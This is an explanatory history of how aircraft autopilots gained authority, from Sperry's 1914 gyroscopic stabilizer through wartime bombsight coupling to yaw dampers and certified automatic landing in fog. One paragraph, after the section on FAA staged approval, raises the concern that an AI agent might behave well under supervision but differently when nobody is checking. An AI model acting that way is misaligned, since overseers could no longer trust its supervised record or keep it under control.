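# How autopilots gained authority, from gyroscopic stabilizers to automatic landing, and whether AI can follow the same path

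## How an autopilot works and what authority means

An autopilot is an automatic system that moves an aircraft's controls to hold an attitude, a course or a flight path without a pilot's hand on them. The simplest only keep the wings level, while the most capable fly an airliner along its route, land it and steer it along the centreline until it has slowed to taxiing speed. Inventors fitted the first simple autopilots to biplanes shortly before the First World War, and about sixty years later airliners were landing automatically in fog. Over those years engineers, airlines and regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) widened the autopilot's authority, meaning what it is allowed to do, and physically can do, without a human acting.

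### Axes, surfaces and feedback

An aeroplane rotates about three axes. In roll, one wing drops and the other rises; in pitch, the nose goes up or down; and in yaw, it swings left or right. Ailerons on the trailing edges of the wings control roll, the elevator on the tail controls pitch, and the rudder on the fin controls yaw. All of them work by changing the airflow. When the pilot turns the wheel right, the right aileron goes up and reduces lift on that wing, the left aileron goes down and increases lift on the other, and the aircraft rolls right.

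The FAA's *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter for pilots, describes two complications that matter just as much for an autopilot. First, roll and yaw interact. The lowered aileron adds drag as well as lift, so the nose tends to swing away from the turn until the pilot or autopilot applies rudder. Second, the rudder becomes more effective as speed rises, so a deflection that barely turns a slow aircraft has a large effect on a fast one. An autopilot tuned for one speed may therefore work badly at another.

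Autopilots work by feedback, which means measuring the result of an action and using the measurement to choose the next one. A wing leveller, for example, is an autopilot that controls only roll. When a gust pushes the right wing down, a sensor measures the bank angle against a gyroscope, whose spinning wheel keeps its direction in space while the aircraft tilts around it. The computer compares that angle with zero and signals a servo, the actuator that moves the ailerons. HowStuffWorks describes a servo with a small electric motor that grips the aileron cable through a slip clutch. Aircraft Systems Tech (2017) distinguishes two common designs, one with a motor that starts, stops and reverses on command, and another with a motor that runs continuously and drives the shaft in either direction through a pair of magnetic clutches. As the ailerons bring the wing back up, the sensor measures a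 smaller angle and the computer removes the correction.

The formula that turns sensor readings into control commands is the control law. For a wing leveller it can be as short as this:

aileron command = −K × bank angle − D × roll rate

Angles and rates to the right are positive, and K and D are constants that the designer chooses. Suppose both are 0.5. With the right wing 4 degrees low and the aircraft not yet rolling back, the command is 2 degrees of aileron to the left. A moment later, the bank is down to 2 degrees and the aircraft is rolling left at 3 degrees per second. The bank term now gives 1 degree to the left and the rate term gives 1.5 degrees to the right, so the net command is 0.5 degrees to the right, which slows the roll before the wings pass through level. Without the rate term, or with K too large, the aircraft can swing back and forth past level, so the designer has to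 choose the constants carefully.

This fast feedback on attitude and rotation rates is the inner loop. A slower outer loop controls heading, altitude or position by sending commands to the inner loop rather than directly to the ailerons. If the aircraft is 10 degrees left of the selected heading, the outer loop might command 10 degrees of right bank, and the inner loop then moves the ailerons as needed to reach and hold that bank. Garmin's *Pitch Axis and Trim* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a current product, where the autopilot uses pitch rate to steady the nose, and the slower steering commands pass through limits on rate and attitude before they reach the servo.

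A fault in the inner loop can upset an aircraft within seconds. A fault in the outer loop may instead produce smooth, stable flight towards the wrong place, which a crew can be slow to notice.

### Four measures of authority

The history of autopilot authority is easier to follow with four separate measures than with one, because the four did not all change together over the decades.

In one sense, authority is how far, how fast and how hard the system can move the controls. Mechanical stops limit the travel of every control surface, whether a pilot or an autopilot is moving it. Designers can limit an autopilot much more tightly with a weak motor, a clutch that slips, or a cap on its commands. A pilot who can override the servo, meaning overcome it by force, is a further check on it. But a weak servo can have much more authority than its motor alone provides if the aircraft also has automatic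 trim. Trim takes sustained loads off the controls. In Garmin's system, the servo measures the torque it is holding, and the automatic trim runs until that torque falls. On most jet transports, the FAA notes, trim works by tilting the entire horizontal stabilizer.

Another measure of authority is which phases of flight the system covers. The autopilot in most light aircraft controls pitch and roll. According to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter on modern cockpits, it can hold a heading and an altitude on its own, or follow a navigation system to fly a programmed course or an approach to a runway. Both uses rely on the same servos, but pilots have come to let them act in more situations.

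Authority also depends on how much time a human has to step in. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual 3-degree descent loses about 12 feet every second, so it is about 16 seconds from the ground at 200 feet, 8 seconds at 100 feet and 4 seconds at 50 feet. The flare, the nose-up manoeuvre that slows the descent just before touchdown, adds a little time. A fault in cruise would normally leave far longer to respond. In terms of safety, a weak servo at 50 feet may therefore have more authority than a strong one at 35,000 feet.

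The last measure of authority is whether a human fallback exists at all. In clear weather a pilot can take over and land by eye, but in thick fog the pilot may see too little to land, which leaves only a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). Even for the most capable landing systems, the FAA still wants a safe go-around to be possible from any point on the approach, except after failures so unlikely that it disregards them.

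### Landing when the pilot cannot see

Autopilots gained authority near the ground in steps based on weather conditions, and the terms for those steps come from the instrument landing system (ILS). An ILS consists of two radio transmitters at the airport. The localizer, beyond the far end of the runway, marks the centreline, and the glideslope, beside the runway, marks a descent path of about 3 degrees. Each transmits two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz, that are equally strong only on the correct path. A receiver in the aircraft measures the difference in their strength, which moves a needle in front of the pilot and can also serve as the error signal for an autopilot's outer loop.

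The receiver measures an angle, which complicates automatic control. One degree off the localizer is about 530 feet sideways at five nautical miles from the antenna and about 106 feet at one mile. A correction that suits the early part of the approach is too strong near the end, so the autopilot must be designed to reduce its corrections as the aircraft gets closer. The landing system also includes ground equipment that the aircraft's operator doesn't own. The beams from this equipment reflect off buildings, terrain and other aircraft, so airports keep traffic out of a protected area around the antennas during low-visibility landings.

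Two numbers set the weather limits for a landing. Runway visual range (RVR) is an estimate, from instruments beside the runway, of how far a pilot can see along it. The pilot's view from the cockpit may be longer or shorter. Decision height is the height at which the pilot must have the required visual cues in sight or go around. The categories in the table combine the two numbers. The figures for Categories II and III come from the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), and the last column converts visibility into seconds of travel at 140 knots.

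| Category | Decision height | Lowest RVR | Runway in view, in seconds of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 1,800 feet | about 8 |
| II | 100 feet | 1,200 feet; 1,000 with automatic landing or suitable head-up guidance | 4 to 5 |
| III | below 100 feet, or none | 300 feet for US airlines | about 1 at the lowest |

These are the standard values, but special authorizations allow exceptions, such as some Category I approaches that go down to 150 feet. Category I does not require an autopilot, so the pilot can follow the needles by hand until the lights are in sight and then land.

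Older books divide Category III into IIIa, IIIb and IIIc, where IIIc means a landing with no decision height and no visibility limit. The FAA dropped those definitions in 2011 and now sets the limit by whichever of three factors is most restrictive: the aircraft's landing system, the crew's qualification or the quality of the approach aid at that runway. A crew authorized to land at RVR 300 may not land below RVR 600 if that is the lowest the runway supports.

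RVR 600 is the least visibility that lets a pilot at 50 feet confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right place. It is not enough for landing by eye without guidance. The FAA requires it where the landing system is fail-passive, which means that after a fault the system disengages without upsetting the aircraft and leaves the pilot to take over. Below RVR 600, airlines need a fail-operational system, which completes the landing after a fault and needs no visual reference for touchdown. The lowest Category III limit is RVR 300 because a pilot still has to see well enough to steer the aircraft off the runway and taxi it.

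### Approving the equipment and permitting its use

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a design meets the safety rules. An aircraft design receives a type certificate, and equipment added later receives a supplemental type certificate. The manufacturer normally shows compliance once, under the rules in force at the time. Each airline must separately obtain permission to use the equipment in given weather, and must keep meeting the operating rules as they change.

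The FAA used to cover both questions in the same guidance documents. Now its 2018 criteria cover operations, and its *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026) covers the equipment. Each describes an acceptable way to show compliance, and an applicant may propose another.

In the equipment analysis, a safe landing is one in which the aircraft touches down between 200 and 3,000 feet past the runway's threshold, with its outer wheels within 70 feet of the centreline of a runway 150 feet wide. A malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a safe go-around must be "extremely improbable", which in the FAA's usage means about one in a billion, or less, per flight hour or per landing. The FAA allows the malfunction to be up to about a hundred times more likely if the system detects the fault and warns the pilot in time to avoid catastrophe.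 That difference roughly indicates how much more reliable the equipment must be when a pilot can't take over in time.

An airline that buys such an aircraft cannot start landing it in fog right away. If the airline has experience only of Category I and wants the lowest Category III limits, the FAA typically asks for 100 landings with the new system in Category I conditions. At least 90 percent must succeed, and an FAA inspector must watch at least 10. The airline then operates for six months with a limit of RVR 1,200, and for another six at 600 or 700. It can go down to 400 or 300 only after that, and 300 requires a system that can also keep steering along the runway after a fault.

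Much of the testing in these months concerns the airline's own maintenance, procedures and training. Airlines with more experience need fewer landings. For at least a year after approval, the airline reports each month how many approaches were satisfactory and how many were unsatisfactory, with reasons for the unsatisfactory ones. It must also promptly report any failure that makes the crew intervene below 100 feet in weather worse than Category I. If problems appear, one possible remedy is to raise the weather limits again, which takes back some of the authority the airline gained step by step.

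This part of aviation interests people who work on artificial intelligence because they face a similar decision about AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools over many steps with little or no human approval of each one. They want to know whether machine authority can grow in the same way, in steps that each rest on evidence from the last. Airlines have one advantage, which is that a landing in clear air uses the same beams, computers and servos as a landing in fog. Fog mainly takes away the pilot's view, so a hundred landings with a pilot watching are fairly direct evidence about the next one, when the pilot can see almost nothing. It is much less clear that an AI agent's good conduct on supervised work is similarly direct evidence about what it will do when nobody is checking.

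## 1912 to 1945: from gyroscopic stabilizer to wartime autopilot

The American inventor Elmer Sperry and his son Lawrence, a pilot, built the first working autopilot. Elmer had already equipped more than 30 US warships with gyrocompasses when the two adapted the gyroscope to hold an aeroplane level in both roll and pitch.

### How the Sperry stabilizer worked

To level an aircraft, a stabilizer needs a reference that stays level when the aircraft tilts. Elmer Sperry's 1914 patent application, *Aeroplane-stabilizer*, described a pair of pivoted rings carrying gyroscopes geared together in pairs. The assembly's weight hung slightly below its pivots, so gravity tended to bring it back to level. In a long turn, such as a spiral descent, the disturbing force keeps acting in one direction and can gradually tilt the reference, and the stabilizer would then hold the aircraft to a false horizon. Sperry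 added an electric motor that pushed the ring back whenever the gyroscopes had swung too far.

The next part was the pickoff, the device that turns movement between gyroscope and aircraft into a signal. Sperry put an electrical contact on the ring and attached a movable arm to the aircraft. When the aircraft rolled, the arm moved off centre and closed a circuit, and a clutch connected the ailerons to a small windmill turning in the airstream. The windmill and clutch were the servo. The gyroscopes did little more than work a switch, which mattered because any load on them would have disturbed the reference.

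With only an on-off switch, the servo would overcorrect. If the right wing were 4 degrees low, the servo would keep moving the ailerons until the wings were level, by which time the ailerons would be so far over that the aircraft would roll past level. Sperry addressed this with a follow-up, a cord from the aileron drive that moved the arm back towards the centre as the ailerons moved. If the linkage allows half a degree of aileron for each degree of bank, the contact opens when the ailerons reach 2 degrees, and the servo stops. As the wing rises to 2 degrees low, the arm touches the opposite contact and the ailerons move back to 1 degree. This correction, proportional to the bank angle, is the K term of the wing leveller's control law. The contacts did not measure roll rate, so they supplied no D term.

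The patented design also gave the machine some authority over the pilot. A small fan, held back by a spring, measured airspeed. If the speed fell below a critical value, the fan closed a circuit that set the elevator for a glide and disconnected the hand levers through which the pilot adjusted the stabilizer. The levers worked again when the speed recovered. The pilot could disable this mechanism with a pin.

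### The demonstration at Bezons

On 18 June 1914 Lawrence Sperry entered the stabilizer in an aeroplane safety competition on the Seine at Bezons, near Paris. William Scheck's account for HistoryNet describes three passes in front of the judges in a Curtiss C-2 flying boat. On the first, Sperry took his hands off the controls and held up his arms. On the second, his mechanic, Émile Cachin, climbed about 7 feet out along the right wing. The aircraft banked under his weight, and the stabilizer levelled it. On the last pass the two men were out on opposite wings, and the pilot's seat was empty. Sperry won first prize among 57 entrants.

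The second pass is the best evidence of the three. Historic Wings (2012) points out that after the first pass, a spectator could have wondered whether Sperry had just trimmed the aircraft to fly straight. On the second, a man standing well out on one wing would have kept rolling a trimmed aircraft over, so something had to be working the ailerons. The last pass was more spectacular but probably a less demanding test of roll control, because the two men partly balanced each other.

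The demonstration took place on a sunny day, in short passes, with one of the machine's developers on board. It did not show how long the gyroscopes would last, how they would behave in rough air or a long turn, or what would happen if one failed. Both accounts add that Sperry then showed a French officer an unassisted take-off and landing. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because the sensors in the patent measured tilt, airspeed and the direction of gusts, but not height, which a landing also depends on.

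### Why adoption was slow

The tests had already shown that such a machine was awkward to supervise. The US Navy had assigned Lieutenant Patrick Bellinger to fly with Sperry, and according to HistoryNet he tended to grab the controls whenever the stabilizer seemed slow. Once, at San Diego, he deliberately held back for too long and the aircraft flew into the water, though both men were unhurt. Historic Wings, a popular history, describes another crash in November 1916, when Sperry accidentally knocked the gyroscope platform in flight. The stabilizer had no second reference to check against, so it followed the misaligned one and flew the seaplane down a smooth curve into a bay.

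The lack of standard cockpit controls was another obstacle. In Curtiss aircraft the pilot worked the ailerons by leaning against a shoulder yoke. Other makers linked the ailerons to the seat's armrests, and the rudder might have pedals, a bar or a steering wheel. A stabilizer that fitted one type of aircraft needed a new linkage to fit another, until manufacturers settled on the stick and rudder pedals of the French Deperdussin company. Demand was also probably lower than the applause at Bezons suggested, because an autopilot is most useful on long flights and few aircraft of 1914 could make them.

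By the end of the 1920s, the flights were longer and the evidence was better. In 1929, TIME reported that a Ford trimotor had flown from Ohio over the Alleghenies to Washington and on to Long Island through wind and fog, with the pilot barely touching the controls except at take-off and landing. By then, the stabilizer had flown the aircraft for nearly 60 hours in trials. The US War Department announced that the automatic pilot "has arrived".

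### Wiley Post and the airlines

The best-known customer was Wiley Post, an American pilot who had flown round the world in 1931 with a navigator, Harold Gatty, and set out in July 1933 to do it alone. Exo Cruiser's *Mechanical Mike* (2013), which draws on a Smithsonian history of the flight, describes the Sperry autopilot in Post's Lockheed Vega. The autopilot weighed 70 pounds and used no electricity. Compressed air spun two gyroscopes at 15,000 revolutions per minute, one as the reference for pitch and roll and the other for heading. Sperry had replaced the electrical contacts with air jets because contacts gave trouble in other autopilots. In level flight, the edges of a disc on the gyroscope covered opposing jets equally. When the aircraft tilted, the disc covered one jet more than the other, and the difference in airflow worked a valve that sent oil to a piston on the control cables.

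The autopilot held all three axes, and Post could turn knobs to change the attitude or heading it held. He still took off and landed by hand, with the autopilot disengaged. He also had to reset the heading gyroscope against the magnetic compass from time to time. And he had to watch his height, because the autopilot held a pitch angle and not an altitude, so the aircraft could sink in a downdraught while its nose stayed level.

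Post flew around the world in 7 days and 19 hours, faster than he and Gatty had managed together. On the last leg, he fell asleep over the Canadian Rockies, and the aircraft kept flying straight and level. The incident shows how valuable relief from fatigue could be, but the autopilot was unreliable. Air & Space Magazine's *Wiley Post Gets His Props* (2010) notes that it broke down several times on the journey and needed repairs. Post could fly by hand or stop to have it fixed, so the breakdowns delayed him but weren't fatal.

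Airlines began adopting the autopilot at about the same time. In October 1931 Eastern Air Transport took 18 reporters and other guests up over Newark in a Curtiss Condor, and they walked about the cabin while the pilot sat with his hands behind his head. TIME called the Condor's autopilot the first commercial installation. It also reported that the airline was embarrassed, because a newspaper had revealed the plan to use the autopilot in regular service before the airline had asked permission from the Department of Commerce, which then regulated flying. The airline said the flight was a preliminary to others for the department's inspectors.

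TIME also reported that a pilot makes about 50 small corrections a minute at the start of a flight but, as fatigue sets in, only about 20 after many hours, while the autopilot corrects at the same rate throughout. The magazine did not explain where the numbers came from, and they appeared in a report of a publicity flight. Its claim that the device eliminated the risk of blind flying was wrong, because an autopilot holding a steady course in cloud can still fly into a mountain.

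Airline service revealed faults that the demonstration had not. About a year and a half later, TIME's *Practiced Robot* reported that Eastern's autopilot had slammed the controls from side to side, jerking the aircraft and straining the control system. These faults were in tuning and mechanical design, and they did not stop the spread of autopilots for long. By August 1938, according to Radio News' *Radio Lands the Plane* (1938), 22 airlines had installed autopilots on about 1,000 aircraft, and autopilots flew three-quarters of the airlines' mileage in level flight.

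That last qualification matters. In under a decade the airlines had handed over most of the cruise, but not take-off or landing.

### Crane's automatic landing

The US Army had meanwhile built a system that did land an aircraft. On 23 August 1937, near Dayton, Ohio, Captain Carl Crane, Captain George Holloman and the engineer Raymond Stout made two automatic landings within an hour in a Fokker C-14B, a slow single-engined transport. Radio-Craft's *Short-Wave Radio Lands Army Plane Without Human Aid!* (1937) contains the two captains' explanation.

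They had coupled a Sperry autopilot to a radio compass, a receiver that finds the direction of a transmitter. Four trucks stood in line with the runway, the farthest about 5 miles out. Each carried a homing transmitter with a range of about 35 miles and a marker beacon that an aircraft could receive only when nearly overhead. The pilot flew to a chosen altitude within 20 miles of the field and closed a master switch. From there the sequence ran as follows:

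1. An altitude control held the height, while the radio compass turned the aircraft towards the farthest truck. The aircraft could start out pointing away from the field.
2. Over each truck, the marker signal retuned the radio compass to the next one, which drew the aircraft into line with the runway.
3. On the way in, a motor on the throttle reduced power for the descent. If the aircraft reached a set minimum height before the last truck, the motor added power to hold it there.
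4. After the last truck, the throttle kept a fixed glide angle and rate of descent until the wheels touched. Switches on the landing gear then idled the engine and applied the brakes.

The Army later made more landings with impartial observers on board, in crosswinds of up to 11 miles per hour. The captains wrote of the "jittery hands" of pilots who had to stay off the controls.

United Air Lines was testing a more cautious arrangement at the same time. Radio beams moved two needles on the instrument panel, and the pilot turned the autopilot's knobs to keep the needles centred. The pilot decided how to correct the aircraft's path, and the autopilot moved the controls to do it. Radio News reported that the airline had made several hundred precise landings this way, and that they were more accurate when pilots resisted the urge to take over.

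The National Museum of the USAF's *First Automatic Airplane Landing* describes the Army's effort as a low-budget project that depended on a few persistent men, who adapted discarded equipment and sometimes bought materials with their own money. Its success did not lead the Army to pursue fully automatic landing, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Autolanding*, and neither source explains why. *The First Autolanding* dates the first automatic landings in airline service to 1965, when British European Airways made them with its Trident jets.

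The design suggests some reasons for the delay. The captains' account includes no flare, so the aircraft met the ground at its descent rate, which a slow, sturdy transport could survive better than a faster one. The radio compass measured the direction to a truck, not the distance from the centreline. The aircraft had one autopilot and one radio compass, and if either had failed close to the ground, the pilot would have had to land. That was tolerable in a test but much less so in fog, which the system was meant for. Crane's team had shown 28 years before the Trident that an aircraft could land itself, but not that it would still do so after a failure. Work on that problem took up a good part of the delay.

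### Autopilots steered by a bombsight

The Second World War extended the autopilot's authority to bombing. To hit a target from high altitude, a bomber had to fly steadily on exactly the right course. At first the bombardier pressed buttons that moved a needle in front of the pilot, and the pilot turned to follow it. Searle (1989) explains in *The bombsight war* that this worked badly in combat because any wavering by the pilot upset the bombardier's aim, and the needle wandered whenever the bombardier wavered.

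Coupling the bombsight to the autopilot took the needle out of the loop. The bombardier kept the sight's crosshairs on the target, the sight worked out the course and the release point, and its steering signals went straight to the autopilot. But the existing autopilots weren't good enough. Sperry's A-3, the airline type fitted to some early B-17 bombers, responded only to how far the aircraft had strayed, and its servos were sluggish, so in rough air it overcorrected and swung back and forth. Norden, the maker of the most widely used American bombsight, built its own autopilot with dampers to stop the swinging, and these slowed its response. Sperry's electronic A-5 also used the speed and acceleration of the departure, in effect:

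control command = −K × angle − D × rate − E × acceleration

Here E is a third constant the designer chooses. The added terms damped the swinging and made the autopilot respond faster to gusts. Searle relied partly on interviews with former Sperry engineers, so company loyalty may have influenced the harsh verdict on Norden's version. But the Army wanted the same features. The Honeywell C-1, the Army's standard autopilot by the end of the war, combined Norden's gyroscopes with rate circuits and servos from the A-5.

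In *The B-17's Automatic Flight Control Equipment*, Willis Frazier described using the system as a squadron operations officer. A switch between the pilots transferred lateral control to the bombardier, who then steered the aircraft through the autopilot for a few minutes. The pilot still had to watch the altimeter because the autopilot had no altitude sensor. A later version gave the bombardier a knob for evasive turns, with an optional bank limit of 12 degrees for safety in formation. O'Mara (2011), in *The socio-technical construction of precision bombing*, found that sharing control this way caused conflict over who controlled the system, and that the pilot's position as commander served to settle it.

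An autopilot could steadily hold the course that the bombsight computed, but this did not guarantee accurate bombing. When more than 250 B-17s attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in October 1943, only one bomb in ten landed within 500 feet of the target, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*. Searle blames much of the bombsights' poor record on the weather over Europe, where cloud could hide the target.

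Mass use also made reliability depend on upkeep as much as design. Carbon dust from the motor brushes in Norden's sight got into its delicate bearings, which crews had to clean and oil repeatedly. Sperry avoided brushes in its new gyroscopes and put the A-5's vacuum tubes through accelerated ageing, temperature cycles and vibration before service. Even an autopilot in good working order had to be adjusted in flight. Frazier turned up the aileron sensitivity until the ailerons chattered, then turned it down just enough to stop the chatter. This gave him the largest usable value of K in the control law.

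Wartime autopilots needed people to maintain them and teach crews to use them. According to the American Air Museum, an autopilot workshop at Hethel in England designed and built its own testers for gyroscopes and amplifiers and set up a training programme for pilots. Honeywell sent civilian representatives to the bomber bases. One of them, Sherm Booen, spent late 1943 and 1944 in Italy teaching crews to use the C-1 with the bombsight, according to an excerpt from his recollections, *From Sherm Booen's "Confessions of a Minneapolis Honeywell Tech Rep"* (Booen, 2020).

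A bomber crew whose autopilot failed at altitude could usually fly by hand, following the needle. Occasionally the manual controls failed and the crew had to rely on the autopilot. In September 1943 the US Army Air Forces released the story of a B-17 that a German fighter had nearly cut in two, severing the pilot's cables to the rudder and elevators. The newspaper report *Details Announced* explains that the crew flew it home on the autopilot, whose motors were in the tail, beyond the break.

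## 1945 to 1988: stabilization that pilots could not do without

When a wartime autopilot failed, the crew usually lost only a convenience and flew on by hand. Losing the autopilot became more serious in jets, because their swept wings made them harder to fly. Designers sweep a wing back to delay the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound, but the sweep also makes an aircraft prone to Dutch roll, an oscillation in which the nose swings from side to side while the wings rock.

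### Dutch roll and its damping

Suppose a gust swings the nose to the left. The aircraft keeps moving in its old direction for a moment, so the air now reaches it from the right. The right wing meets that air more squarely than the left wing and produces more lift, which rolls the aircraft left. Meanwhile the fin, like a weathervane, turns the nose back to the right. The nose swings past centre, the air comes from the left, and the sequence repeats in the opposite direction. The swing dies away mainly because the tail, as it moves sideways, meets the air at an angle that produces a force opposing its motion.

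Engineers measure how fast it dies with the damping ratio, ζ, which is 0 for a swing that never fades and 1 for a return to centre with no overshoot. Between those values, the part of the swing left after one full cycle is:

remaining fraction = exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

With a damping ratio of 0.05, about 73 percent of the swing remains after one cycle and about 20 percent after five cycles. With a ratio of 0.35, only about 10 percent remains after one cycle. *Computing Open-Loop Eigenvalues* gives a ratio of just 0.0348 for a standard teaching model of the Boeing 747 flying at 40,000 feet and 0.8 times the speed of sound. Each cycle takes between 6 and 7 seconds and leaves 80 percent of the swing.

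That figure is so low partly because of altitude. Air at 40,000 feet is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft has to fly about twice as fast to get the same lift with its wings at the same angle to the air. When the tail swings sideways at a given rate, the faster air meets it at about half the angle, and the force that damps the swing is about half as strong. The force that turns the nose back into the airflow stays the same for each degree of sideslip, so the aircraft swings as readily as before but takes longer to stop swinging.

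In *A Study of the Problem of Designing Airplanes with Satisfactory Inherent Damping*, written for the US government's aeronautical research agency, Campbell and McKinney (1954) examined the effect of sweep by calculating the motion of five imaginary fighters at subsonic speeds. Four of them formed a series from a long straight wing to a short one swept back 60 degrees. At the lowest lift setting, typical of fast flight near the ground, all five behaved about the same. At higher lift settings, the damping got worse with each step towards a shorter and more swept wing. No single property was responsible, because changing any one of several properties of the fighter with 45 degrees of sweep to its straight-winged value made it almost as stable as the straight-winged design.

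### How a yaw damper works

A pilot can correct Dutch roll by hand, but often does it badly. *Airplane Yaw Damper* (Cook, Pfafman and Schairer, 1954), a Boeing patent filed in 1950, explains that in a large aircraft at high altitude, the pilot is slow to notice the swing and then holds the correction after the aircraft has started back, pushing it out to the other side. A bigger fin helps, but enlarging it beyond a certain size brings little benefit because it also catches more of every side gust.

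Their device moved the rudder against the yaw rate. A simplified equation that leaves out roll shows why this works:

yaw acceleration = −ω² × yaw angle − 2ζω × yaw rate + N × rudder angle

Here ω is the natural frequency of the swing in radians per second, and N is the yaw acceleration that each degree of rudder produces. The damper sets the rudder angle to −K × yaw rate, which adds to the damping term and nothing else:

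new damping ratio = ζ + NK / 2ω

If ω is 1, N is 0.5 and the aircraft starts with a ratio of 0.05, K has to be 1.2 to reach 0.35, which means 1.2 degrees of rudder for every degree per second of yaw. The patent gave a range of 0.3 to 1.3, and the inventors found that the aircraft flew best at the most sensitive setting.

A normal turn also involves yaw, which this simple damper would oppose. In a turn at 3 degrees per second, it would hold 3.6 degrees of rudder against the turn throughout. AOPA's *Yaw dampers*, an article from an American pilots' association, notes that an aircraft whose damper stopped all yaw would not turn very well. The usual fix is a washout filter, which passes changes in the signal but lets a steady signal fade. With a time constant of 5 seconds, the 3.6 degrees of rudder falls to 1.3 after 5 seconds and to less than 0.2 after 15. The 747's Dutch roll oscillates quickly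 enough that about 98 percent of its signal passes through the filter.

MathWorks' *Yaw Damper Design for 747 Jet Aircraft*, a tutorial from an engineering software company, shows that the filter restores normal turning but reduces damping. The target damping ratio is 0.35. Plain feedback raises the ratio to about 0.45, but it stops the aircraft from staying banked after the ailerons move, which pilots expect it to do. With the filter, the aircraft turns normally again, but the best ratio is about 0.305, below the target. The tutorial's model, which includes roll, needs roughly twice as much rudder as the simple equation suggests.

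### The B-47, the 707 and the 727

Boeing needed the yaw damper for the B-47, a six-engined jet bomber with thin swept wings that first flew in 1947. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-47's Deadly Dominance*, Dutch roll, which the damper fixed, was one of the technical problems that delayed the bomber's mass production.

Campbell and McKinney reported growing concern in the armed services and among some manufacturers about the weight, cost and complexity of artificial stabilizers. The services worried most about maintenance. Campbell and McKinney thought that better design could avoid much of the need for these devices. They recommended as little sweep as the required speed allowed, a longer wing, and weight kept close to the aircraft's centreline. They also warned that if designers kept settling the shape first and checking the stability afterwards, all aircraft of this type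 would probably need artificial help. That is roughly what happened to large jets, because sweep made every flight faster and a damper was a small addition.

Boeing developed the KC-135 tanker and the 707 airliner from one prototype. Early tanker crews flew without a yaw damper. *Flight Control Systems Properties and Problems* (McRuer and Johnston, 1975), a survey for NASA, lists the KC-135A among aircraft that went into Dutch roll even in smooth air, and whose pilots made the roll worse when they tried to correct it with the ailerons. *Case Study KC-135R 63-8877* (Albright, 2014) counts 74 crashes of the tanker and its close relatives between 1958 and early 1999. Albright thinks the tanker's poor lateral stability and the missing damper caused several of them.

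The 707 entered airline service in October 1958, according to the FAA's chronology. Many of its new pilots came from straight-winged propeller aircraft and had never experienced a serious Dutch roll, so Boeing taught them to recover from one with the damper switched off. On 19 October 1959, a Boeing instructor, Russell Baum, was teaching this recovery near Seattle to a Braniff captain, John Berke, who was on his first flight in the type. HistoryLink's *Boeing 707 jetliner crashes near Oso in Snohomish County* describes the flight. Berke made several good recoveries at cruising speed. Baum then slowed to 155 knots with the flaps down and began letting the bank pass 25 degrees, the limit in Boeing's manual. Another Boeing test pilot on the flight deck warned against it. On the next demonstration, the aircraft banked between 40 and 60 degrees and Berke misapplied the controls. The aircraft rolled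 past 90 degrees to the right, snapped back to the left and went into a spin.

Baum leveled the aircraft, but three of the four engines had torn off and the wings were on fire. It came down on a riverbank. The four men who had moved to the tail survived, and the four in the cockpit died. The Civil Aeronautics Board blamed an improper recovery from a Dutch roll that exceeded the company's bank limit, and found "no valid reason" for starting the roll so violently. Nothing in the aircraft had failed beforehand. The 25-degree limit was only written in a manual, so an instructor could ignore it.

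Fins were another way to improve the 707. Scott (2013), in *Mystery of Yaw Damper*, a thread on a pilots' forum, notes that the changes from British certification included a fin under the tail. The 707 still kept its yaw damper, and other systems came to depend on it. Schoenman and Doniger (1965), in *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft*, list the damper among the major elements of the 707's automatic landing equipment.

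The three-engined Boeing 727, in service from 1964, had two rudders, one above the other, with a damper on each. An airline's minimum equipment list, which is an approved document, states which items may be out of order when an aircraft departs and what conditions then apply. A pilot writing in *Mystery of Yaw Damper* recalls that a 727 could leave with one damper out, subject to restrictions, but not with both. By this account, the DC-8 could fly without its only damper, with no limit on speed or height, and the 747 needed one of its two. These are recollections, and the rules changed between revisions, but the differences make sense because each rule depended on how well the aircraft flew with the damper off.

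Where a restriction did apply, it was often a maximum altitude. *Why is yaw damper inop limited to a maximum altitude?* (2011) gives the reason explained above, that thin air damps the swing less. Flying lower restores some natural damping to replace what the machine had supplied. The pilot was still the fallback, but only at altitudes where a pilot could control the swing.

Pilots who relied on dampers also lost practice at recovering from Dutch roll. After about 1999 the tankers had what Albright calls a very good yaw damper, and losses became rare. But in 2013 one tanker broke up over Kyrgyzstan during a Dutch roll, killing its three crew members. Air Force investigators found that a fault in the rudder control system had started the Dutch roll, and that the crew did not recognize it and made it worse with the rudder.

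### Why a damper could stay on all the time

The usual autopilot servo works in parallel with the pilot, moving the control surface and the cockpit control together, so the pilot can see and feel what it is doing and push against it. A yaw damper has to make small corrections continually, and a parallel servo would make the pedals twitch throughout the flight, which would be intolerable. Cook and colleagues therefore put their actuator in series, inside the linkage, where an electric motor lengthened or shortened one rod by less than half an inch while the pedals stayed still. One of the patent's stated aims was that the pilot should not notice the damper working.

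An actuator that a pilot cannot feel is also one whose faults a pilot may not feel, so its power to do harm matters more. The patent's answer was to limit it to 5 degrees of rudder each way. In a series linkage the two inputs add:

rudder angle = pilot's command + damper's command

Suppose a rudder can move 25 degrees each way. If a fault drives the damper to its limit of 5 degrees right, the pilot can cancel it with 5 degrees of left pedal and still has another 20 degrees available. If the damper could command all 25 degrees, full left pedal would only bring the rudder back to the centre, and the pilot would have no travel left to steer with. At high speed, the sudden deflection might break the fin before the pilot could respond. McRuer and Johnston describe a tight limit on travel, small enough that a fault cannot cause structural damage, as the most common protection for series actuators.

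Five degrees is enough because the damper works best on small swings. With K at 1.2, it reaches its limit at a yaw rate of about 4 degrees per second, and its correction does not increase at higher rates. That suited the aircraft because the damper was supposed to keep large swings from building up.

To gain more authority without giving up this protection, some designers joined a small, fast series actuator to a slow trim motor that could move the surface through its full travel. When the actuator stayed off centre for too long, the trim motor took over the load. This worked, but McRuer and Johnston found that it could confuse pilots. In a long manoeuvre, the stick force faded as the trim motor took over, and the pilot then had to push the opposite way to return to where the manoeuvre had begun.

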